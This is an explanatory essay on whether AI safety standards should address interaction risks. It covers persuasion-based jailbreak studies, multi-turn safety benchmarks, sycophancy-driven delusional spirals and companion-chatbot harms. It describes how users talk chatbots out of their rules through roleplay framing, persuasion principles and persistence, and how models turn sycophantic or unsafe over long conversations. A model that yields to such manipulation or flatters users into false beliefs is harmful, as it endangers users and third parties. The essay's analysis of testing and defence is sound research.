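# Should AI safety standards cover the ways people use and manipulate chatbots?

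## What AI safety standards are and what counts as a risk from user interaction

AI safety standards are documents that set out how organisations should design, test or manage artificial intelligence to keep the risk of harm tolerable. Committees of experts write them, and companies, auditors and regulators use them. Much of this work concerns the technology and the procedures of the company behind it. Critics argue that it leaves out harms that arise only in use, when a person persuades a chatbot to break its rules, or when a chatbot misleads its users or makes them dependent on it. Whether a standard could address such harms depends a good deal on what a standard is, and the people who write standards use the word more narrowly than everyone else does.

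### Standards, laws, codes and company rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) supply the usual definition of a formal standard, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts that wording in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Recognised bodies include ISO and IEC themselves, the engineers' association IEEE, and CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards.

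The members of ISO are national standards bodies, and each has the right to sit on any technical committee whose subject interests it. The main committee for AI is JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. According to NIST, it had published 28 documents by June 2024 and was preparing 33 more. In the United States, private organisations run the standards process and federal agencies take part as one stakeholder among many, while some other governments direct their experts to develop particular standards. In the European Union, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for "harmonised" standards to support a given law. Outsiders can find that process hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, pressed for more openness about it in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards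 for AI* (2026).

Standards are voluntary, unlike laws, but a legislature can attach legal consequences to them, as the EU did in its AI Act of 2024. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. In October 2026 the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026), on the trade site Ingenieros.es, describes it as the first harmonised standard of its kind. Companies rely on such standards even though they are voluntary. In a 2026 text amending the Act, the Council of the EU gives the late arrival of standards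 as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

A code of practice reads like a standard, but no standards body has approved it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models consists of commitments divided into measures. Measure 8.1, for example, requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The wording is open enough that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is largely an attempt to work out what that one commitment means. Government agencies also publish voluntary guidelines, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes these guidelines from standards.

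A company can set and change its own policy without anyone else's agreement. For example, Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots (chatbots people use for ongoing emotional or social contact), set a minimum age of 16 in the EU and 13 elsewhere in its 2024 terms of service.

### Conformity assessment and the need for a test

Someone has to check whether a product or organisation meets a standard. Standards writers call this conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines as "a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Testing, inspection, auditing and certification are ways of doing it. The assessment can cover a product, process, person, organisation or management system.

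That last list matters more for AI than it may seem to, because an auditor can certify that a company has sound procedures for spotting risks and named people to deal with them even if nobody has measured how its chatbot behaves with a user. Such a certificate is still useful, and NIST regards process-based documents as especially important while the field lacks the metrics for performance-based standards. But the certificate is evidence about the company, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about the chatbot.

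An assessor must be able to check any requirement on the product itself. The clearest guidance is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which was written for drafters of safety standards on any subject. In its example of a mobile machine, the standard should set the distance within which the machine must stop when it travels at 20 km/h. Two testers who measure that distance will then agree on the result. The guide also advises drafters to keep subjective words to a minimum unless the standard defines them.

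An assessor checking the requirement "the chatbot shall not make its users unhealthily dependent" would need a measure of dependence, a period over which to observe it, a comparison group and a threshold between pass and fail. Without these, two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

How soon such measures will be ready is a matter of judgement, and NIST's published view is cautious. In 2024 the agency listed red teaming (testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail) and the evaluation of "impacts on people in realistic settings" among the methods that may need more research before anyone can standardise them. It placed the design of human-AI interaction in its least mature group of topics, where standards would help but the foundations for them are missing, and the topic was still in that group in NIST's slides of March 2026. That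 entry concerns people who make decisions with the help of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots or persuasion. NIST's general warning that a standard written before the science is ready can do more harm than good still applies to them.

### The model, the system and the interaction

The word "chatbot" can refer to a model or to the system built around it, and Character.AI shows the difference. The model is the trained program that produces text in reply to text. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, calls it the "engine under the hood" in *Deaths linked to chatbots show we must urgently revisit...* (2024). The system is the product that a company builds around the model. Fraser described Character.AI's system as including an interface that imitated text messaging and a range of ready-made characters to talk to. A company could build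 a homework helper with no characters around the same model, and it would be a very different product for users.

The interaction is the exchange between the product and a particular person. With the same model and system, one user may ask a single question about a film, while another may talk every night for months with a character they have become attached to.

Developers can build technical safeguards into the model or into the system around it. The main safeguard in the model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further on requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it is much less likely to comply. Because this training changes the model's parameters, its effect carries over to every product that uses the model, but it does not guarantee refusal. Safeguards in the system include content filters and access limits. A content filter is typically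 a separate program that checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the user does, and blocks what it classes as forbidden. Access limits, such as age checks, message caps and account closures, restrict who can use the product or how much they can use it.

People often call all these controls guardrails. Fraser also uses the word for risk management, documentation and human oversight, as the Australian government did in its plans for regulation. Two people can therefore agree that chatbots need better guardrails while one means a filter and the other means a duty to study the users.

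### Three kinds of interaction risk

An interaction risk is a risk of harm that depends on how a person and an AI system interact, not just on the system itself. It takes at least three forms, which differ in who does what to whom.

**Users who manipulate the chatbot.** Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's car, and the chatbot refuses. Over the next several messages, the user sets up a story about a locksmith and an apprentice, and the chatbot gives the instructions as dialogue. The user deliberately sought this outcome, but it harms the neighbour, who took no part in the conversation.

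**Chatbots that harm or manipulate their users.** Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old in the United States, formed a deep attachment to a character on Character.AI, withdrew from his family and friends, and later died by suicide. His mother sued the company. According to Fraser, the chat transcripts in the lawsuit include sexual conversations and discussion of suicide. The lawsuit is one side's account, and the order of events does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, but the case illustrates a type of harm that falls on the user and that the user did not seek. Harmful manipulation in the strict sense is a narrower category of this harm, in which the chatbot deceives a person or exploits a weakness to change what they believe or do, and the change harms them.

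**Honest misunderstanding and over-reliance.** A man with kidney disease asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller he can take. He does not mention the disease because he does not know it matters, and he follows an answer that would have been right for most people. He is harmed because he left out that fact and trusted the reply too much, although he broke no rule and nothing deceived him.

The phrase "manipulation of chatbots" describes only the user with the locksmith story, but people in the policy debate often use it, or "misuse" or "chatbot safety", for all three. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse from unintended harm, and divides unintended harm by whether it falls on the user or on someone else. Its term "interaction harms" covers problems such as manipulation and over-reliance that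 build up through repeated use, so it is narrower than interaction risk as defined above. The paper also reports that safety tests with human subjects or several turns of conversation tend to be red teaming or automated attacks, both of which assume a malicious user. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to have tested thousands of long conversations, yet have learned almost nothing about cases like those of the boy and the man with the painkillers.

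Some cases fall into more than one category. A lonely teenager may coax a companion chatbot into breaking its rule against sexual talk, and then be harmed by the conversation that follows. A remedy for one risk can also create another. Stricter refusals make a chatbot harder to manipulate with the locksmith story, but they may also lead it to turn away someone who asks about medicines for good reason. Guide 51 addresses this problem in general terms and advises drafters to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another that is intolerable.

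### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers have long used the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO/IEC define as use that the supplier did not intend but "which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A version of the definition worded for manufacturers, in the Serbian standards institute ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, adds that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Makers of machinery in Europe already have to allow for such misuse in their risk analyses, as the German occupational safety body KAN points out in *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The AI Act has its own definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*.

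Guide 51 requires drafters of standards to consider both the intended use of a product and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Chatbot standards need to cover both. Persuading a chatbot to break its rules is misuse, and it is foreseeable wherever users share techniques that work. Treating a general chatbot as a doctor, against the supplier's advice, is also foreseeable misuse. Growing attached to a companion chatbot is not misuse, because the product is meant to provide continuing emotional contact. Any resulting harm comes from intended use, so a standard that covered only misuse would miss it.

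The guide limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Dependence that makes someone ill would count, but a chatbot persuading a user of a falsehood about an election probably would not, however deceptive its methods.

Standards bodies have to decide whether a formal standard should require developers to assess, test and limit interaction risks, and if so which ones: manipulation by users, harm to users, or honest misunderstanding and over-reliance. A standard could require some of these steps without the others. To assess a risk, a developer identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, works out what could go wrong, and estimates how probable and how severe it is. A standard can require this without an agreed metric, but testing for the risk requires a method that different assessors can repeat.

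Guide 51 sets a strict order for measures that limit risk. Safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, which may never replace the other two. For a companion chatbot, the rough equivalents might be a decision not to offer romantic characters to minors, a content filter, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

Drafters also have to decide who assesses the risks. Under the guide, a committee can analyse known hazards itself and write specific requirements to address them, or it can leave the analysis to the manufacturer. If it leaves the analysis to the manufacturer, a chatbot company would decide for itself which interaction risks its product poses.

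## The argument that technical safeguards leave out part of the risk

Most safety tests score a chatbot's answers one at a time, and most content filters work the same way. A chatbot could pass every test, with all its safeguards working, and still do harm that depends on who the user is or how the conversation develops. Critics conclude that developers should also have to examine how people interact with their chatbots, and some would make this a requirement in formal standards. Their claim about the tests is well supported, although some of the figures cited for it are weaker evidence than they seem, but their conclusion about standards needs further argument.

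### What single-answer tests do not measure

Ibrahim and colleagues call a test static if it covers only isolated inputs and outputs, and interactive if it follows a conversation over several turns or measures how using the chatbot affects a person over time. People or programs can carry out either kind. For example, a program that plays a realistic user and adapts to the replies can carry out an interactive test, and a study in which a thousand volunteers each rate one answer is static.

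They find three faults with commonly used tests. Most stop after one answer, though people talk to chatbots over many turns. Most also don't account for differences between users. And the tests measure what the model writes rather than its effect on the reader, which is where the harm occurs.

The man with kidney disease who took the usual dose of painkiller illustrates the second fault. The answer he received was right for most people, and an average score can hide the people for whom it was wrong. A chatbot could fail in half its conversations with a group that makes up 2% of users, never fail with anyone else, and still score 99%. Models also respond differently depending on who the user seems to be. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which the user's apparent identity affected whether models refused dangerous requests, and in which models gave more toxic replies to African American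 English than to Standard American English.

The third fault concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Correctly classifying a reply is enough when testing for illegal content, but a tester who finds manipulative language still does not know whether it changed anyone's decision. The test can miss harm or report harm that did not occur, because a warm reply that makes one user dependent may simply comfort another.

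Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. A developer can cheaply lengthen a test by having a program play the user, and can vary the simulated users by writing more profiles. Measuring an effect on people requires human participants, and for something like dependence it also takes weeks or months.

### Compositional and emergent harm

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that tests of single answers can miss. In compositional harm, each reply looks benign but the repeated pattern does damage. In emergent harm, the chatbot behaves badly only after several turns.

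*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a compositional harm in which every reply can be true. The user in the model starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. Vaccines are in fact safe, so each piece supports their safety with probability 3/5 and counts against it with probability 2/5.

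An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random, so 40% of its reports point the wrong way. A sycophantic chatbot, which favours whatever the user has just said, reports a fact that supports her opinion if it has one. When she voices the false opinion, the chance that both facts point the right way is (3/5)² = 36%. The other 64% of the time, the chatbot gives her a true but misleading fact. Each misleading fact multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5, so receiving twelve more of them than facts that point the right way takes her from even odds to more than 99% confidence. As she grows more confident in the falsehood, she voices it more often and receives more misleading facts.

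Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that selected true facts to support the user's belief in only one round in ten brought simulated users to 99% confidence in a falsehood significantly more often than an impartial one did. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The parameters are arbitrary, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are, but they show that a conversation can end in a delusion even if a fact-checker would approve every reply.

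Some evidence from real conversations is consistent with this argument. In the chat logs analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of the chatbots' messages contained a summary of what the user had said, which is in itself quite harmless. Useful conversations also contain many summaries, so a tester could not identify harmful conversations by counting summaries.

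*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) provides a clear example of emergent harm. The study gave eight models 500 scripted conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, plans to treat it without a doctor, and asks for help with medication. In two follow-up messages, the user keeps to the plan but changes the approach, for instance by asking what doctors usually prescribe. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe answer, 61.4% later included unsafe guidance.

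The two kinds of harm need different remedies. A doctor who read the later replies in Jamil and Schmitt's conversations could identify the unsafe one, so a longer test would expose the problem, and a filter that considered the earlier messages might block it. In compositional harm, no single reply is unsafe, so a longer test helps only if someone also scores the whole conversation or its effect on the user.

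Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles for designing such tests. Testers should base scenarios on what users want and how they work with the system, since someone who delegates a task is in a different position from someone who chats with no goal. They should also set out in advance how a feature of the model might lead to a behaviour, and how that behaviour might affect the user, so that they know what to vary and what to measure. The effect they measure could be a change in the user's beliefs, mood or actions, or in the quality of the work produced.

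The last principle concerns how to involve people, and every option has drawbacks. Chat logs record real behaviour, but they rarely show what caused it, and companies hold most of them. Controlled experiments can show causes, but they are expensive and artificial. Simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but they can understate the differences between real groups.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

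The idea that testing a system's parts cannot show whether the whole is safe is older than chatbots. Safety engineers used to examine each component for ways it could fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the system. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argued that this method fails where software and people interact freely, because accidents can then happen even when every component works.

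In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects to treating reliability as safety. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but someone can use it to marginalise a group of people. Weather models are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists input filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response among the processes that affect one another, and notes that engineers who analyse each one separately may miss what they do together. For example, a memory feature that accurately stores what a user says and a model that is pleasantly agreeable could together repeat the user's false belief to him every day as an established fact.

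In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied this thinking to testing generative AI. They sorted evaluations into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They called capability tests "critical, but insufficient". For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the system produces false statements. A human interaction study examines whether people believe them, which depends on who the people are and how the product labels its output. Researchers studying systemic impact look at effects such as a loss of trust in shared media.

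A survey of the evaluations available in October 2023 found few that dealt with human interaction. That survey is now three years old, and researchers have since published many tests that span several turns of conversation. But most of those discussed here use scripted or simulated users, so they show more about how the model behaves than about how people are affected.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the wider view. Its main example is a phishing email, which may look like any other work email about a deadline. Because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

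The essay supports the case about dependence and manipulation less than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it sets aside over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice as an area where "studying models makes sense". Following the whole conversation would not help prevent phishing either, since the conversation can look as innocent as the email. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences further downstream, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They also make exceptions for content that a model should refuse to produce in any context, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and little in the original essay contradicts it.

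If safety depends on context, a standard needs a context to test in. Dobbe even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. A companion chatbot has a fairly definite use and a recognisable group of users, so a committee could specify realistic test conditions for it. This would be harder for a general assistant that people use for tax returns, homework and personal confessions, because the committee would have to choose some uses and leave out others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which discusses a method based on Leveson's work, warns that even a thorough analysis carries a risk, because the more detailed it is, the more easily people may take passing it as proof that a system is safe.

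### The arithmetic of long conversations

A simple calculation supports testing whole conversations. Let p be the probability that a chatbot gives an unsafe answer in any one turn, and suppose that each turn is independent of the others. The chatbot gets through n turns safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one unsafe answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, this is about 5% over ten turns and 39% over 100. A small test of single prompts could easily miss a 0.5% failure rate, since the probability that 200 separate prompts produce no failures is 0.995^200, or 37%.

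The assumption of independence ignores how failures cluster. With the same average of 0.5% per turn, if one conversation in 200 goes wrong at every turn and the others never do, only 0.5% of conversations contain a failure, however long they last. If no conversation contains more than one failure, 50% of 100-turn conversations contain one. That is the maximum, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. This rule is called the union bound, and *TRACE* (2026) applies it to unsafe answers. A measured rate of 0.5% per turn can therefore mean failures in 0.5% to 50% of 100-turn conversations.

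The rate can also change as a conversation goes on. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that rates of safe responses fell in conversations that reached a depth of 101.

Published tests show that the formula can underestimate or overestimate the risk. In Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations, 26.4% of first answers were unsafe. If every answer had independently carried that same risk, about 60% of the three-turn conversations would have contained an unsafe answer. The actual figure was 71.6%, because the rate rose to 63.0% on the second turn and was still 53.1% on the third. Using all three rates in the formula gives 87%, which is too high because the unsafe answers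 tended to occur in the same conversations.

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in the role of companion to a simulated user who pressed for harmful behaviour. On average, 9.80% of one-turn conversations and 28.14% of seven-turn conversations were unsafe. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, the seven-turn figure would have been 51%.

Liao and colleagues also report that 83.58% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations first went wrong after the first turn, which they call delayed onset. This does not show that the conversation made the chatbots worse, because a constant failure rate would produce a similar result. A chatbot with a 4.6% chance of failure on every turn would also fail in about 28% of seven-turn conversations. About 84% of its first failures would come after the first turn, because there are six later turns in which to fail. The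 result is still a good reason to run longer tests.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, come closer to showing that one turn affects the next. When a reply contained humanlike behaviour, such as a claim to have feelings, the next reply was more likely to contain some too. But some conversations may have prompted such behaviour throughout, which could also explain the pattern.

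Developers need to test whole conversations because the calculation wrongly assumes that turns are independent and p is constant. If that were true, single-answer tests would be enough, since a developer could measure p on separate prompts and calculate the risk for a whole conversation. The formula is no use for compositional harm, because p is zero at every turn and the result is therefore zero too.

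### From a gap in the tests to a remedy

A gap in testing is a reason to change the tests, but who should set the rules is a separate dispute. A formal standard is only one way to change them, since developers can add conversation-level tests voluntarily and legislators can require them.

Testing before release also has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work on its own for long periods, that had behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, OpenAI could pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. It concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use. The model was not a companion chatbot, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots of that kind. A standard that required monitoring after release, as well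 as tests before it, might catch some of the problems that the tests alone would miss.

The contrast between technical safeguards and interaction risks can also mislead, because a harm that arises in the interaction may still have a technical remedy. Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers address sycophancy directly, which means changing the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with mental health experts to retrain its model on signs of distress and emotional reliance. The company later added safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant context forward so that the model can recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that these notes improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

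Those figures describe the chatbot's replies and don't show whether users fared better. A change that reduces one harm can worsen another. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of nine chatbots with simulated users, warns that more empathetic replies may reduce openly harmful behaviour while encouraging emotional dependence. Developers therefore have to look beyond single answers to find out whether a technical change worked.

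Ibrahim and colleagues qualify their own argument. They write that once experiments with people have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, developers can check for that behaviour with a quick static test. Their example is the work on humanlike behaviour, which uses an automated test where a program plays the user for five turns and software counts 14 behaviours in the replies. To check whether the counts were meaningful, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to show many of these behaviours and the other to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people gave the first an average of 4 and the second 3.25.

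So the counts track something that people perceive, but seeming human is not in itself a harm. The two versions also differed in many behaviours, so the experiment does not show which ones mattered. A committee that wanted a test for dependence would need a similar experiment that measured dependence over a much longer period. Ideally it would include the people most at risk, but researchers cannot ethically expose them to that harm.

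Such a proxy could also become less reliable over time, because a developer who trains a model to score well on it might remove the telltale phrases without changing the effect on users. A standard could account for this by requiring the automated test at every release and a new study with people at longer intervals, or whenever the product or its users change a great deal.

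## Experiments in which users try to talk chatbots out of their rules

It is easier to study how people manipulate chatbots than how chatbots affect people, because researchers don't need human subjects. They can send a model thousands of messages and count how often it breaks its rules. The main evidence on ordinary persuasion comes from two studies led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The studies show that persuasion can get chatbots to break their rules, but not how often real users would succeed or how much harm would follow.

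### The two Wharton studies

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic, both of which it was supposed to refuse. They tested seven principles of persuasion, such as deference to authority, from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. For each principle they wrote a message that used it and a control message of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and message type, or 28,000 in all. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those with persuasion.

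That result is now mostly of historical interest, and even at the time it varied more than the averages suggest. In a larger set of 70,000 conversations with more insults and substances, persuasion raised compliance by 28 percentage points instead of 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion made a difference in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, compliance was already too high or too low for persuasion to show an effect.

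The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a request in writing before they answer. The researchers dropped the insults and asked only for help in making regulated substances. They piloted every candidate substance from US government lists and chose six that the models sometimes, but not always, agreed to help make. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two message types, for a total of 126,000.

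Newer models often answer only partly, so the researchers used three grades: refusal, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, but without key details such as quantities) and full compliance. Another language model graded the responses. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that human raters checked a sample of 70 conversations, and that the headline figures count partial compliance as compliance. On that measure, persuasion raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 and the odds of compliance by a factor of 1.9, although Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, describes the odds as more than doubling.

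The main result pools the three models, but compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Averaged over models and substances, the rise ranged from about 7 points for the weakest principles to about 36 for the strongest. Meincke and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the principles, because the effect depended heavily on how they worded each message.

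The average effect was less than half as large as in the first study. Meincke and colleagues give two reasons: the first study used a smaller model without reasoning, and insulting the user was an easier request. The second reason doesn't explain much, because compliance with the drug request rose by 38 points in 2025, almost as much as compliance with the insult request. The models, the substances and the grading all changed between the studies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop reflects better safeguards.

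The newer models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt in their written reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when this happens. The researchers responded by making the cues less obvious.

### What the experiments show about ordinary users

The researchers randomly assigned conversations to the two message types, so the difference in compliance must come from the wording. None of the messages exploited a software flaw, which supports Meincke's remark to Knowledge at Wharton that people "may not need to be computer security experts" to misuse a model.

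These studies do not show how often an untrained person would succeed in talking a chatbot out of its rules. They used scripted messages in English instead of human users, and the researchers had refined those messages after seeing how models reacted to more obvious ones. Some of the final versions don't look like anything an ordinary user would type. All three models in the follow-up are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, so the results may not carry over to the larger ones.

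The follow-up's 126,000 conversations used only seven pairs of messages, which the researchers reused for every model and substance. If the messages in one pair differed in some way other than persuasion, the comparison would be flawed for all three models. The 21 positive results are therefore closer to seven independent findings.

Small differences in wording greatly affect how often chatbots comply. None of the control messages in the follow-up used persuasion, yet their average compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on which persuasion principle they were matched to. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. In the 2025 study, control rates for the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Some of the chatbots' seemingly human response to social pressure may just be sensitivity to phrasing.

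Persistence might also work as well as persuasion. Suppose a user makes the plain request in two separate conversations, each with a 35.3% average chance of compliance. The chance that at least one succeeds is between 35.3% and 58%, depending on how much refusals cluster on particular substances and models. The Wharton studies did not compare persuasion with repeated plain requests. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compared persuasion with repetition in tests of whether eight models would give in to a user who pushed a particular answer. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional appeals and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. Those tests concerned answers rather than refusals, so they only suggest what the Wharton studies would have found with a repetition control.

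The Wharton team calls the models "parahuman" and regards susceptibility to persuasion as a general property of language models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this susceptibility is so uniform. Jordan tested door-in-the-face, another textbook persuasion technique, on nine models, using requests for negative opinions about institutions. The technique raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% on Anthropic's Opus 5 and also raised it on three other Anthropic models. It lowered compliance by 15.5 to 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not significantly raise compliance on any of the three models in the Wharton follow-up.

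The experiments provide even less evidence about harm. The grader checked how much detail a reply contained, not whether the instructions would work. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes helped with, which excluded any that the models always refused. That was a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means neither 35.3% nor 51.3% estimates how often models assist with dangerous requests in general.

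### What a standard would have to allow for

The Wharton studies can't directly show that a model can pass a test with plain requests and then fail under pressure, because the follow-up excluded requests that the models always refused. A draft benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons provides better evidence. It compares a model's safety score on ordinary prompts with its score when the same kinds of request come with an attempt to get round the safeguards. In MLCommons's published results for the draft, 35 of 39 models received a lower grade under attack.

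Models can become much more likely to give unsafe answers as a conversation goes on. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests models with a patient who asks a medical question and then pushes for an unsafe answer over four more turns. Models agreed to something unsafe in 5.9% of first replies and 75.7% of last ones. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the technology company Cisco tested 15 models with other kinds of attack and found that they failed more often in conversations than on single prompts, and that the two tests ranked them differently.

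Even a short test under pressure can be useful. In *MedPRESS*, unsafe agreement had already reached 58.5% after the patient's first push. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 84% of the cases in which a model had given in by the end began right after the first push. A committee could therefore require a second turn in every test with little extra work, and use longer conversations only for a sample.

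Results also go out of date with each new model, and newer models are not always safer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether models would write persuasive messages in favour of plainly harmful acts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a safety certificate for the older model would not have been a reliable guide to the newer one.

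A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Jordan notes that eight of the nine models in that study were available only under names that refer to whatever version the company currently deploys, so anyone who repeats the experiment may be testing a different one. An assessor would have to record the exact version, and the standard would have to state which changes require a new test.

Publishing test messages can also make a test less reliable, because a developer could train a model to refuse those messages without making it any more resistant to new ones. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret for this reason, but the Wharton team put examples of its messages online. Anyone can obtain a formal standard, so a committee would have to specify how testers should write new messages, but not include any test messages.

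The control rates varied so much with wording alone that two laboratories writing their own messages could easily disagree about the same chatbot. This makes it harder to meet the requirement in Guide 51 that different testers reach the same result. Requiring many different wordings per request would reduce the problem and would be a better use of a testing budget than running the same few messages 500 times.

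### A security problem or an interaction problem

Meincke and colleagues conclude that "the vulnerability is sociological, not technical". This describes the attack well, but a sociological attack can still have a technical remedy. For example, a filter that recognises instructions for making a drug can block them whatever the user said to get them. Companies also treat it as a security problem when a con artist talks an employee into revealing a password, even though that takes no technical skill.

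On this view, user manipulation is a matter of technical robustness and belongs in security standards. MLCommons takes this approach in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, and designed its benchmark to supply evidence for audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The draft benchmark covers only single-turn attacks in English. Its automated grader had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, which MLCommons considers too high for important decisions.

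*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) offers the best evidence that technical defences can work. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that defeats a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, such a method cost under $300 to find. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found belonged to a known class with a known defence.

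FAR.AI has also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. It isn't a formal standard, but a committee could adopt much of its approach. FAR.AI acknowledges that a model can meet it and still be insecure. The leaderboard covers only the most serious kinds of misuse, where developers have most reason to invest. A company with strong defences there may not protect its other rules, such as those on sexual roleplay with minors, equally well.

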